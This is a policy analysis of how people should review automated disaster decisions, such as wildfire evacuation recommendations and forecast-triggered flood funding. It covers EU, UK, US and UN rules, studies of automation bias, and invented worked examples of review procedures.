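Bond presents the Start Fund's approach very favourably and gives no figures for how often its committees were right. The article does acknowledge information gaps and possible bias. It argues convincingly against fixed triggers in conflict but doesn't show that committees predict conflict well; they may only be the best option available.

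### Money

For a well-understood hazard such as river flooding, releasing money automatically seems better than having an official review the decision at the last minute. Where records exist, designers can test the threshold against decades of past floods. An official with a few minutes and no independent information is unlikely to improve on the rule. If money is released and no flood comes, families can still use the cash, and the loss falls on donors and whoever needs the fund next, whereas villagers bear the loss if a flood comes and no money has been released.

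She should still be able to stop an obvious mistake, such as a payment to the wrong country or a release triggered by a broken gauge. Beyond that, people are more useful for adding releases than for blocking them when a missed flood is far worse than a needless release, as in the earlier flood example. A fund could therefore keep a separate reserve for a committee to spend when local staff report a flood that the model has missed. That reserve would probably have to come from grants, because reinsurers want fixed triggers.

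The argument for a fixed rule is weaker when the model is new, the place has few records, or the help would be useless if the forecast were wrong. It hardly applies to conflict.

### Evacuations

A fixed rule is much harder to defend for an evacuation order than for a disaster payment. A fund can make up for a missed payment later, at least in part, but residents may die at home if an evacuation order doesn't come, or on the road if it sends them towards the fire. A county may also have had too few large evacuations to test a threshold, and its next fire may start somewhere with different roads and winds.

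A good reason to prefer a commander to a fixed rule is that crews and residents often report things the rule doesn't take into account, such as a blocked road or a fire behind the mapped front. If she has no such reports, or no time to consider them, her approval adds little. The risk of irreversible harm isn't in itself a reason to keep her, because she can also cause it by hesitating. But a county would still need evidence that the rule works on fires like this one before removing her, and neither the 38.93% study nor the general experiments provide it.

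Automation is easier to justify for the steps before an evacuation order. Software could call in staff, prepare alerts and ask for shelters to open when a fire reaches a set distance, since the county can easily reverse all of these steps. A few hazards might also justify an automatic public warning. If sensors detect that a dam has failed and the water will reach a campsite in ten minutes, a siren should probably sound without anyone's approval, provided campers know which way to run and the operators have tested the sensors.

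## What do laws and institutional policies require of the reviewer?

The European Union's most detailed rules on human oversight of AI are in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose requirements mostly apply to uses of AI classified as high-risk. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system, but the Act doesn't generally require someone to approve each output. It is unclear whether evacuation software counts as high-risk, and a funding trigger probably doesn't.

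### Whom the AI Act binds

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines both terms. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority and can be a public body. If Ladris sold Prime to a Spanish region, Ladris would be the provider and the region would be the deployer. Los Angeles County could use Prime for its own fires without having any duties under the Act.

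The Act covers deployers established in the EU, even if they use the system's output elsewhere. A German charity running a high-risk system for a flood in Togo might therefore be bound. International organisations are exempt only for law enforcement and judicial cooperation. The exemption wouldn't cover a UN flood programme, but the UN's legal immunities would make it hard for a national regulator to enforce the Act against one.

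The software must also be an "AI system", meaning it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. FUNES, the learned flood model in Togo, would probably qualify. A rule that releases money whenever a forecast passes 60% probably wouldn't, even if the forecast comes from a learned model, because people wrote the whole rule.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

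The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, sets out the requirements for human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
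- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

For an evacuation commander, the most important power is the power to override the software's recommendations. A stop button is less useful because the software only gives advice, and a safe halt is hard to define. If the list of evacuation zones goes blank during a fire, a commander who has come to depend on it may be worse off than one who never had it.

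Article 14 requires a second opinion only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The rule does not cover evacuation recommendations, even one that would send 5,000 people onto a canyon road. Requiring separate checks is sensible, since working in pairs did not significantly change how many errors students made in Skitka's experiment.

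The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It does not specify how long a reviewer should have, or what protects her if she refuses a recommendation. A regulator could interpret "authority" and "support" to cover both. But a town whose only emergency manager is also answering the phones could claim that she is trained and authorised, and the article sets no minimum review time that a regulator could cite against the town.

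*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisational chart won't prove compliance. It recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Article 26 of the Act doesn't list these items, so an agency could dispute whether it needs them all.

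If an agency that deploys a system has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, the agency must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend its use. A commander may then have to manage without the system in the middle of the fire season. After a serious incident, which includes a malfunction that leads even indirectly to someone's death, the agency must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

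High-risk systems must also log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes of these logs, including identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for many disaster inquiries. Investigators of the Eaton fire were still clarifying a phone call and two text messages 16 months later. A log of system events could also show that an official approved an order at 2:14 a.m. but not why.

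### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's treatment of automation bias is weak, even though it appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 14 requires the provider to enable reviewers to stay aware of the bias. But the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and psychologists have linked it to motivation and organisation as well as to design. A vendor could put a warning on the screen while a county gives its commander one minute to check ten zones. Article 26 requires the deployer to provide trained reviewers, which may help, but it doesn't mention automation bias.

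The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that bias affected a decision, a regulator would need some idea of what an unbiased reviewer would have done, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this will often be difficult or impossible to establish. Suppose a fund manager releases money on a 60% flood forecast despite one low gauge reading, and the river stays within its banks. She may have ignored the reading because she trusted the model too much, or considered it and reasonably decided that the forecast was better evidence. A regulator can't tell which she did from the fact that no flood occurred.

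The cockpit experiments support doubts that awareness of automation bias prevents it. The students in Skitka's study followed most of the aid's wrong instructions despite a warning that it could be wrong. But Article 14 also requires that the reviewer be able to override the system, and an inspector could test this by having a vendor show what happens after a commander rejects a recommended zone. The criticism is therefore more damaging to the clause on automation bias than to Article 14 as a whole.

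Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act doesn't treat a design likely to cause automation bias as grounds for classifying a system as high-risk, so a screen that shows only a ranking of zones is no more likely to be classified that way than one that also shows the ranking's uncertainty. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias, and ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself as a risk.

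### Does evacuation software count as high-risk?

Most of these duties apply only if the software's intended use appears in the Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The closest entry, point 5(d), covers AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches emergency first response services, or sets priorities for dispatching them. An evacuation order doesn't necessarily dispatch responders, so on a literal reading, a program that only recommends which zones to evacuate might not be covered.

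The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make it easier to argue that evacuation software is high-risk, because first response services may include organisations that provide "search, rescue, and evacuations". Software that ranks streets for sheriff's deputies to clear sets priorities for a first response service, so it is probably high-risk. The draft's examples for point 5(d) don't include a program that only recommends evacuation orders, so it is unclear whether one would qualify.

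The draft does classify several kinds of wildfire software. A program that models how a fire might spread is not high-risk if it has no link to dispatching responders, but one that also gives a clear recommendation about where to send staff is, even though people still make the decision. The European Commission explains that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human sign-off. Ladris's promise that a commander reviews every order would not by itself exempt Prime.

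Human review can still matter under a separate exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks. The draft exempts a tool that interprets wildfire or flood risk before a probable emergency to help decide where to station firefighters, because analysts and the competent commander will evaluate and confirm the priorities. This seems to conflict with the rule that human involvement doesn't affect classification. According to the draft, though, human involvement can help show that the tool's task is only preparatory.

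Software that ranks evacuation orders probably wouldn't count as preparatory. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft as saying that a system can't be preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. The draft also treats connected components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a vendor couldn't avoid the rules by selling its fire forecast and its dispatch advice as separate modules.

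A program that estimates how fast a zone can empty would probably not fall under another entry in Annex III, which covers safety components in the operation of road traffic. According to Cuatrecasas, the draft limits this entry to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and excludes those that only inform people or optimise its use.

The uncertainty matters in practice because the EU helps pay for this kind of software. In a paper on disaster risk, the European Commission (2025) lists "evacuation and response optimisation" among the AI capabilities its research programme has produced.

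### Does a funding trigger count?

A flood trigger probably fits the high-risk list less well. Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use, or that others use on their behalf, to evaluate whether "natural persons" (individual human beings) are eligible for essential public assistance. A flood trigger evaluates a river, and the money often goes first to a National Society or a UN agency rather than to individuals.

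The legal requirements may change when someone has to choose which households get the money. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of draft examples, treats software that ranks applications for income support as high-risk when resources are limited. An AI system that a European government used to rank families' claims for flood relief would probably be high-risk too, but one used by a charity acting independently probably wouldn't be, because point 5(a) covers only public authorities and those acting for them.

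| Software | Likely position under the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Map of possible fire spread | Not high-risk | General forecasting |
| Recommendation of where to send fire crews | High-risk | Guides dispatch |
| Early risk analysis that a commander evaluates | Exempt | Preparatory task |
| Ranked evacuation orders without dispatch advice | Unclear | Moves residents, not necessarily responders |
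| Flood model that releases money to an aid agency | Probably not high-risk | Doesn't evaluate individuals |
| Ranking of families' claims for public flood relief | Probably high-risk | Affects access to public assistance |

The European Commission could still change these examples. It published them in a draft on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

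### When the duties begin

Even if an evacuation system is high-risk, its provider and deployer don't have to meet these requirements yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties for uses listed in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

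Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management for AI providers. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Until a standard for human oversight is published, each provider has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means for, say, a list of evacuation zones.

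Software already in use may be exempt for longer. *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the Act covers a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the duties begin. But *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL, lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use. A regional government that installs evacuation software in mid-2027 might therefore have about three years before Article 14 applies to it.

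### Decisions about people and decisions about places

Data protection law instead gives rights to the people affected by automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover some contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The rule binds whoever controls the personal data, whether or not the software is high-risk under the AI Act.

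In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having someone sign off on the computer's answer. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which automatically calculated credit scores that lenders used to decide on loans. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, if an aid organisation scored families by need and its staff nearly always paid in that order, the scoring could count as the decision no matter who signed the payment list.

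The UK has kept a similar idea but loosened the restrictions. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act sets no minimum review time, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Organisations may generally make significant decisions without such involvement, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and request human intervention.

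These rules probably don't cover most evacuation recommendations or flood triggers, because they protect people whose personal data has been processed. A fire model uses wind, slope and the number of cars on a road. An order based on it can force a family from their home, which is a significant effect, but the model hasn't evaluated that family. The rules would be more likely to apply if the software ranked zones using phone locations or a register of disabled residents, or if a zone contained only three houses, where information about the place is nearly information about the people in it.

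Someone refused a loan by a computer can have more legal protection than someone whose village a flood model leaves out. The loan applicant may be able to demand that a person review the decision, but the villager usually has no personal score to contest and may never learn that a threshold excluded her.

### Federal agencies and American counties

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for how US federal agencies manage "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, train the people who operate them, and ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability. Where practicable, the systems must also have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of serious harm. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these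 requirements in some circumstances.

A federal system that recommends evacuations would have a good chance of counting as high-impact. The Energy Department's use of Dataminr is harder to classify. If staff treat its alerts as one source among several, they might not be a principal basis for any decision. The argument for calling the software high-impact is stronger if it has replaced the team that would otherwise have looked for incidents.

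The memorandum doesn't bind counties, so it places no duties on a sheriff who approves a list of evacuation zones from software her county bought. A state law, a grant condition or the purchase contract could impose similar duties. In California, the clearest legal reason for having a person order an evacuation is still the Penal Code, which doesn't require the officer to question the software's advice first.

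### Aid organisations' own policies

In 2022 the UN's Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of UN agencies, endorsed internal principles for the ethical use of AI that apply wherever those agencies work. Under the principles, people should be able to oversee AI systems and override their decisions, and organisations must not, as a rule, hand life-and-death decisions over to AI. An evacuation order could well be such a decision. It is less clear whether a cash payment before a flood counts, although withholding it might lead to deaths. The principles don't settle such cases, and residents can't sue under them.

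Applying the principles to CERF would also require deciding which part of a release involves AI. If the release is triggered when a conventional forecast crosses a fixed threshold, perhaps no part does, and $4 million can go out without an AI policy applying. If a learned model produces the forecast, the principles apply to the model, and officials could argue that they exercised their oversight when they endorsed the framework.

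The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works mainly in armed conflicts, has had an AI policy for its own work since 2024. The policy doesn't bind the IFRC or a National Society such as the Togolese Red Cross. For an IFRC payout, the rules for early action protocols matter more. They put human review before the forecast, whether the forecast comes from a physical model or a machine-learning model.

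## What would explicit, documented and overseen authority require?

A policy that keeps people in charge of an agency's software can still leave staff unsure who makes the decision during a fire. To put the policy into practice, the agency must write down who may decide what, keep a record of how they decide, and have someone else check both.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that divides oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs, such as when a commander changes an evacuation order. In the systemic layer, engineers and experienced staff look for patterns over weeks or months, then retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce regulations and contracts.

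They tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in exposed risks they might otherwise have overlooked, but they didn't measure whether it helped anyone catch more errors. A disaster agency could use the template to identify what it hasn't settled about its arrangements, but not to show that they work.

### Who may decide

This is what a written allocation might look like for an invented county and an invented flood fund.

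| Question | Evacuation | Flood money |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | County board, after a public meeting | Fund's board, after hearing from people along the river |
| Who may order or release? | Incident commander | Duty manager |
| Who may refuse or change it? | The commander, including zones and routes | The manager, for listed faults or strong contrary evidence |
| Who deputises? | Operations chief, then the sheriff's watch commander | A second manager in another office |
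| What if nobody answers? | A warning goes out after 8 minutes | The money goes out after 24 hours |
| Who may suspend the software? | The commander for one fire, an outside panel for all | The manager for one release, an outside panel for all |

The allocation of authority has to match the law. In California, the sheriff might need to delegate the power to order an evacuation to the commander, or send an officer who holds that power to sit beside the commander.

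Naming several overseers can weaken oversight if their duties overlap. In the hiring example, filling in the template showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues also list unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a risk in air traffic control. An agency can reduce this risk by giving each power to one person at a time and stating exactly when a deputy takes over.

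The air traffic example is a good model for what the reviewer should be able to do. A controller can accept a recommendation, override it, modify it, ask a pilot or colleague to verify it, turn off part of the system, or refer the problem to technical staff. A commander whose screen offers only "approve" and "reject" has two of those six options. The most important missing option is probably the ability to modify, because a recommendation can include the right evacuation zone but the wrong road.

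An agency also has to decide whether the software may ever block the official's decision. Kahn and colleagues describe how Airbus uses "hard" limits that prevent pilots from, for example, flying dangerously fast, while Boeing uses "soft" limits that trigger a warning but that pilots can override. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, so neither approach is obviously wrong. A hard limit seems sensible for a payment larger than the fund's budget. A soft limit is safer for an evacuation, because an order covering 400,000 people is usually a mistake but might be right.

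### When nobody answers

Deputies reduce the chance that a recommendation goes unanswered, though perhaps by less than one would expect from their number. If each person misses one call in ten, and the misses are independent, three people will all miss the same call only once in a thousand. But a mobile outage during a fire could cut off all three at once, so at least one of them should be somewhere else and have a radio.

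The agency needs a default for the rare case in which nobody answers, and the argument for it differs between evacuations and money. Suppose the software recommends an evacuation, and let e be the chance that the order would do harm, for example by sending people towards the fire. Let G be the number of lives a good order saves compared with a warning, and H the number lost because of a harmful order. Sending the order automatically is better when (1 − e)G is greater than eH. If e is 5%, this means H must be less than 19 times G. If e is 30%, H must be less than about 2.3 times G.

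That is a strong argument for an automatic order if the county has tested its software and knows that e is small. Few counties will have enough large fires to know this. The value of e may also be higher than usual when nobody answers, because the outage that cut off the commander may have cut off the sensors too. Until a county has better evidence, a prewritten warning seems a reasonable compromise. It can tell people to get ready, and tell anyone who needs extra time to leave now, while the dispatcher keeps trying to reach someone who can give an order.

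Releasing disaster funds is the better default when a manager doesn't respond to a request for sign-off. The flood is just as likely without a reply, so a forecast above the fund's threshold still justifies the payment.

A default can't help if the software never recommends anything, so any fire captain or village committee should be able to request an evacuation order or a release of funds. The request should set the same deadline for a decision as a recommendation would. These proposals rest on reasoning rather than trials, so an agency should test its defaults in drills before relying on them.

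### What to write down

A decision record needs enough detail for an outsider to work out what the reviewer knew and what she did with it.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and inputs | Version 4.2, wind readings from 1:50 a.m. | Whether an update or old data caused an error |
| Uncertainty shown | Fire arrives in 100 to 160 minutes | Whether she could see the worst case |
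| Her view before the recommendation | "Evacuate Hillside" | Whether the software changed her mind |
| Contrary evidence | Crew reports a blocked road | Whether anyone looked for it |
| Reasons for agreeing or overriding | "Crew can see the flames from the ridge" | Whether she had information the model lacked |
| Time spent | Four minutes | Whether she could have checked anything |

The model version matters because an update can make a reviewer's experience out of date. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 Max without explaining it well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, and 346 people died. Kahn and colleagues report that the pilots didn't respond to the software as Boeing had assumed they would. A commander should hear about a change to the fire model before her shift, and the record should show which version she used.

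The wording of the uncertainty may also affect how she treats it. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in a medical setting. In one, people saw the same error rate presented either as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error, and emphasising the risk worked better against the AI's bias. "Wrong on one fire in ten" may therefore be a better label than "90% accurate".

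Reviewers should give reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding, because otherwise they can avoid paperwork by approving everything. In the earlier calculation of an official's own penalties, a report required only for overrides could raise her threshold for overriding from 50% to 75%. If both choices require the same report, the extra work no longer favors approval and the threshold returns to 50%. This adds paperwork, so the reasons should be short. During a fire, a reason can be one spoken sentence on a recorded channel.

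Air traffic control systems already log every action controllers take and what they say to pilots and supervisors. A similar recording in Los Angeles would probably have settled whether a firefighter suggested evacuating Altadena before midnight. However, people may speak less frankly if they expect recordings to be used in an inquiry.

Time spent is the easiest field to misread. A hundred approvals in under five seconds each are good evidence that nobody checked anything, but ten minutes on one screen may only mean that the manager was away from the desk.

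### Does it help to decide first?

The most demanding field to fill in is the reviewer's own view, recorded before she sees the recommendation. Asking for it is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

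*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test with AI advice. It analysed answers from 199 people in the US, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

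| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist bad advice, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had never seen its advice. Making people answer first worked no better than making them wait or click a button. Total accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. On the three quarters of questions that the AI got right, the averages imply that people were correct about 72% of the time when they saw the advice at once and 67% with forcing. That calculation is rough, and the five-point gap could be chance.

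If the gap is real, it matters more for a reliable system. If the AI were wrong on only one question in 20 and the same rates held, forcing would gain about one right answer per 100 questions and lose nearly five. It would be worth using only if catching an AI error mattered about five times as much as getting an ordinary question right. That could well be true for an evacuation but is less likely for a cash payment that families can use anyway.

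Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing may have increased automation bias. People in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment also rated the forcing designs as more complex, so busy staff might look for ways around them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

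Deciding first can also make a reviewer stubborn. In one of the studies reported in *Bias in Psychologists' Diagnostic Reasoning*, psychologists had three successive chances to test a first diagnosis, and they sought to confirm it at rates of 90%, 84% and 77%. The paper suggests writing down evidence for and against each part of a decision, but it did not test this remedy. A disaster record should include evidence against both the commander's first view and the software's recommendation.

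A commander's first answer, given before she sees the software's recommendation, is worth recording even if it doesn't improve her final one, because it lets an auditor measure how much she relies on the software. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AIs, uses two such measures: how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong. Both require the first answer. If a county records only the final order, an auditor can't tell whether the commander agreed with the software or gave in to it.

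### Checking agreements as well as overrides

Auditors tend to look at overrides because they are few and come with a written reason, but this misses the errors the reviewer let through. In the earlier example of 200 flood recommendations, the reviewer overrode 15 and agreed with 185, and 14 of those agreements were wrong. An audit of every override would find none of the 14. A random sample of 30 agreements would contain about two of them on average and have a 92% chance of containing at least one.

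The auditor then has to recognise a wrong recommendation, which can take a hydrologist a day per case, so thirty cases might take more than a month of work. A fund could reduce this work by sampling more heavily from unfamiliar rivers and from approvals that took only seconds. It should still pick some cases at random, because errors may occur where nobody expects them.

### Drills with planted mistakes

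Large fires are too rare to show how well a commander catches an algorithm's errors, so a county has to test her with deliberate ones. Researchers have done this with doctors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six radiologists each examined 200 mammograms. Without telling them, the investigators shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which left the altered ratings plausible.

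In an earlier experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions so that they would trust the system, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' from 79.7% to 19.8%.

An evacuation drill could copy both designs by starting with a run of good recommendations and then planting a believable mistake, such as a ranking based on an old road map. Some drills should leave a threatened zone off the list to test for omission errors. Staff should know that some drills contain mistakes, but not which ones. Nobody should plant a mistake in a real emergency.

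Because the organisers of a drill know which recommendations are wrong, they can also count how many of those the commander catches and how many good ones she rejects, which they can't do from an override log. A precise estimate takes many cases. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. At two errors per drill, even that estimate takes ten drills, so it makes more sense to pool results from many commanders and use them to judge the procedure rather than any one commander.

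Drills are less certain to make people better at catching errors, because the training in Skitka's experiment reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

### What should reviewers answer for?

Experiments on accountability disagree, perhaps because their details differ. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability can improve performance. Students in that experiment made fewer automation bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But when Mosier and colleagues assigned accountability to professional pilots, it made no significant difference.

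The pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also studied people who perceived themselves as accountable. These findings are only correlations, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel responsible. Still, they give an agency a reason to doubt that putting a name on a form will change much. The agency would probably do better to hold the reviewer accountable for her accuracy and for what she checked, and never for speed alone.

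Incentives may also help. In an experiment with 853 people reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), monetary stakes made participants more willing to withhold judgement. When participants saw AI advice, the stakes also increased the number of correct answers. A reviewer should therefore be able to record "I can't tell" and pass the decision to someone with better information.

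Scoring a hydrologist against outcomes is fair only if the score allows for luck. One method, the Brier score, takes the probability someone gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. A lower score is better. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of a flood and the hydrologist gives 35%. If there is no flood, the model scores 0.36 and the hydrologist 0.12. If there is a flood, the model scores 0.16 and the hydrologist 0.42. One flood shows almost nothing, but the averages over many forecasts show whether the hydrologist knows something that isn't in the model.

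An official also needs protection when she overrides the software for good reasons and turns out to be wrong. Otherwise she has the incentive described earlier to sign recommendations she doubts. A written rule could equalize the penalties for wrong overrides and wrong agreements by basing both on what she knew at the time, as shown in the decision record. Reasonable agreements deserve the same protection, because if a wrong override carried a much lighter penalty than a wrong agreement, she would override too readily and the county would get many needless changes.

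### Someone who can switch it off

A commander can reject a bad recommendation, but she can't see that the same fault has affected six other counties. In the air traffic example, compliance officers can demand evidence, require corrections and suspend a system. They may work for the same organisation as the controllers, but their roles are separate and outside regulators oversee them. A county that bought its own software has more reason to seek outside oversight, because suspending the software would mean admitting that the purchase was a mistake. The vendor has even more to lose from a suspension. A state panel with its own budget would be better placed to decide whether to suspend the software.

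The panel needs the decision records, the drill results and a written standard for suspension. It should also compare the software with what would replace it, since a mediocre fire model may still be better than a paper map and a tired commander. Air traffic organisations often keep basic backup systems that do just enough for every aircraft to land safely. They also often test changes in simulation and use them only after several weeks without an incident. A county could cheaply maintain a similar backup by holding one drill a year without the software. Long testing has a bigger drawback, because it might delay a useful correction until after the fire season.

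### Ten minutes to order an evacuation

In this invented example, a fire is moving towards a zone called Hillside at 2 a.m. Hillside has 900 cars, and Canyon Road can carry 600 an hour, so the zone takes 90 minutes to clear if everyone leaves at once. The fire could arrive in as little as 100 minutes, so the commander has ten minutes to decide.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software alerts the commander and shows her the fire, the wind and the crews' reports, but no recommendation |
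| 1 | She says on a recorded channel that she would evacuate Hillside. The software then recommends evacuating it by Canyon Road |
| 2 | Her intelligence officer asks the nearest crew for anything that contradicts this |
| 4 | The crew reports a fallen power line across Canyon Road |
| 5 | She keeps the order but changes the route to Mill Road, which can carry as many cars, and says why |
| 6 | A dispatcher reads back the zone, the route and the area that will receive the alert |
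| 7 | The alert goes out |

If she hadn't responded by minute 3, her deputy would have taken over, followed by the sheriff's watch commander at minute 6. The automatic warning would have gone out at minute 8. The read-back guards against making a good decision and then sending the wrong message. Kahn and colleagues say that badly designed drop-down menus were central to the false missile alert in Hawaii.

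The commander and the software agreed about the zone, so deciding first gained her nothing this time. The call to the crew was more useful. If Mill Road could have carried only 450 cars an hour, Hillside would have taken two hours to clear and she would not have had the ten minutes. She would have had to send the order immediately and consider where people could shelter if they couldn't get out in time.

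A week later, an auditor listens to the recording and finds that the model had no information about road closures. The auditor reports this to the vendor and the state panel, and checks whether commanders in other counties approved routes with the same fault. If crews stopped the fire before it reached Hillside, the order still counts as a good decision, because the fire could have arrived in 100 minutes. The county can use the case as a drill, with the blocked road as the planted mistake.

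### Three days to release flood money

In the second invented example, a model gives a 60% chance of a flood in 72 hours. Aid workers need 48 hours to get cash to households, which leaves 24 hours for review. The fund's threshold is 20%.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software checks the country, the budget and whether every gauge is reporting. Staff start preparing the payments |
| 1 | The manager sends the rainfall and gauge readings to a hydrologist, without the model's figure |
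| 8 | The hydrologist estimates a 35% chance, because one gauge has read too high since spring |
| 10 | The manager releases the money, and records the faulty gauge as contrary evidence |

The hydrologist can give a first estimate without being influenced by the forecast, but the manager can't, because the alert already tells her that the forecast has passed the threshold. The decision stays the same because the forecast and the hydrologist's estimate are both above 20%, even though they seem far apart. If the hydrologist had said 10%, the manager would have had 14 hours left to call a second expert. Under a contract with a fixed trigger, she would have had to pay anyway, and the estimate would have been useful only for changing the trigger later.

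If she hadn't answered by hour 20, the second manager would have taken over. If neither had answered, the money would have gone out at hour 24.

If the river then stays within its banks, the auditor doesn't count the release as a mistake, and adds the two Brier scores to a list of earlier ones. It is more urgent to find out why nobody had fixed the gauge since spring, because the fault could affect every forecast for that river.

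### Does this take too long?

Without the road check, Hillside's order might have gone out at minute 1 instead of minute 7. The delay did no harm because the commander had ten minutes to spare, and it kept 900 cars off a blocked road. But if she had had no time to spare and the road had been open, the six-minute delay would have left the last 60 cars in the zone when the fire arrived, since Canyon Road can carry ten cars a minute. The procedure therefore needs an exception. If the check would take longer than the time she can spare, she should send the order first and check the roads while people pack.

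Most of the other work can happen months earlier.

| | Before the emergency | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | Thresholds, zones, car counts, delegation, deputies, message templates, drills | First view, one call for contrary evidence, a spoken reason, read-back |
| Flood money | Threshold, household lists, payment contracts, hydrologist on call, defaults | Data checks, independent estimate, written reason |

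The flood review doesn't delay the cash in this example, because staff spend those ten hours preparing the payments, which they would have to do anyway. They finish 48 hours after the alert, a day before the flood is due.

The preparation is a heavier burden than the delay. A county's only emergency manager can't be her own deputy or audit her own decisions. Several counties could share a rota of deputies and a set of drills, and a state could pay for the auditors. Negotiating these arrangements would take months, and counties would need to finish before their commanders used the software on real fires.
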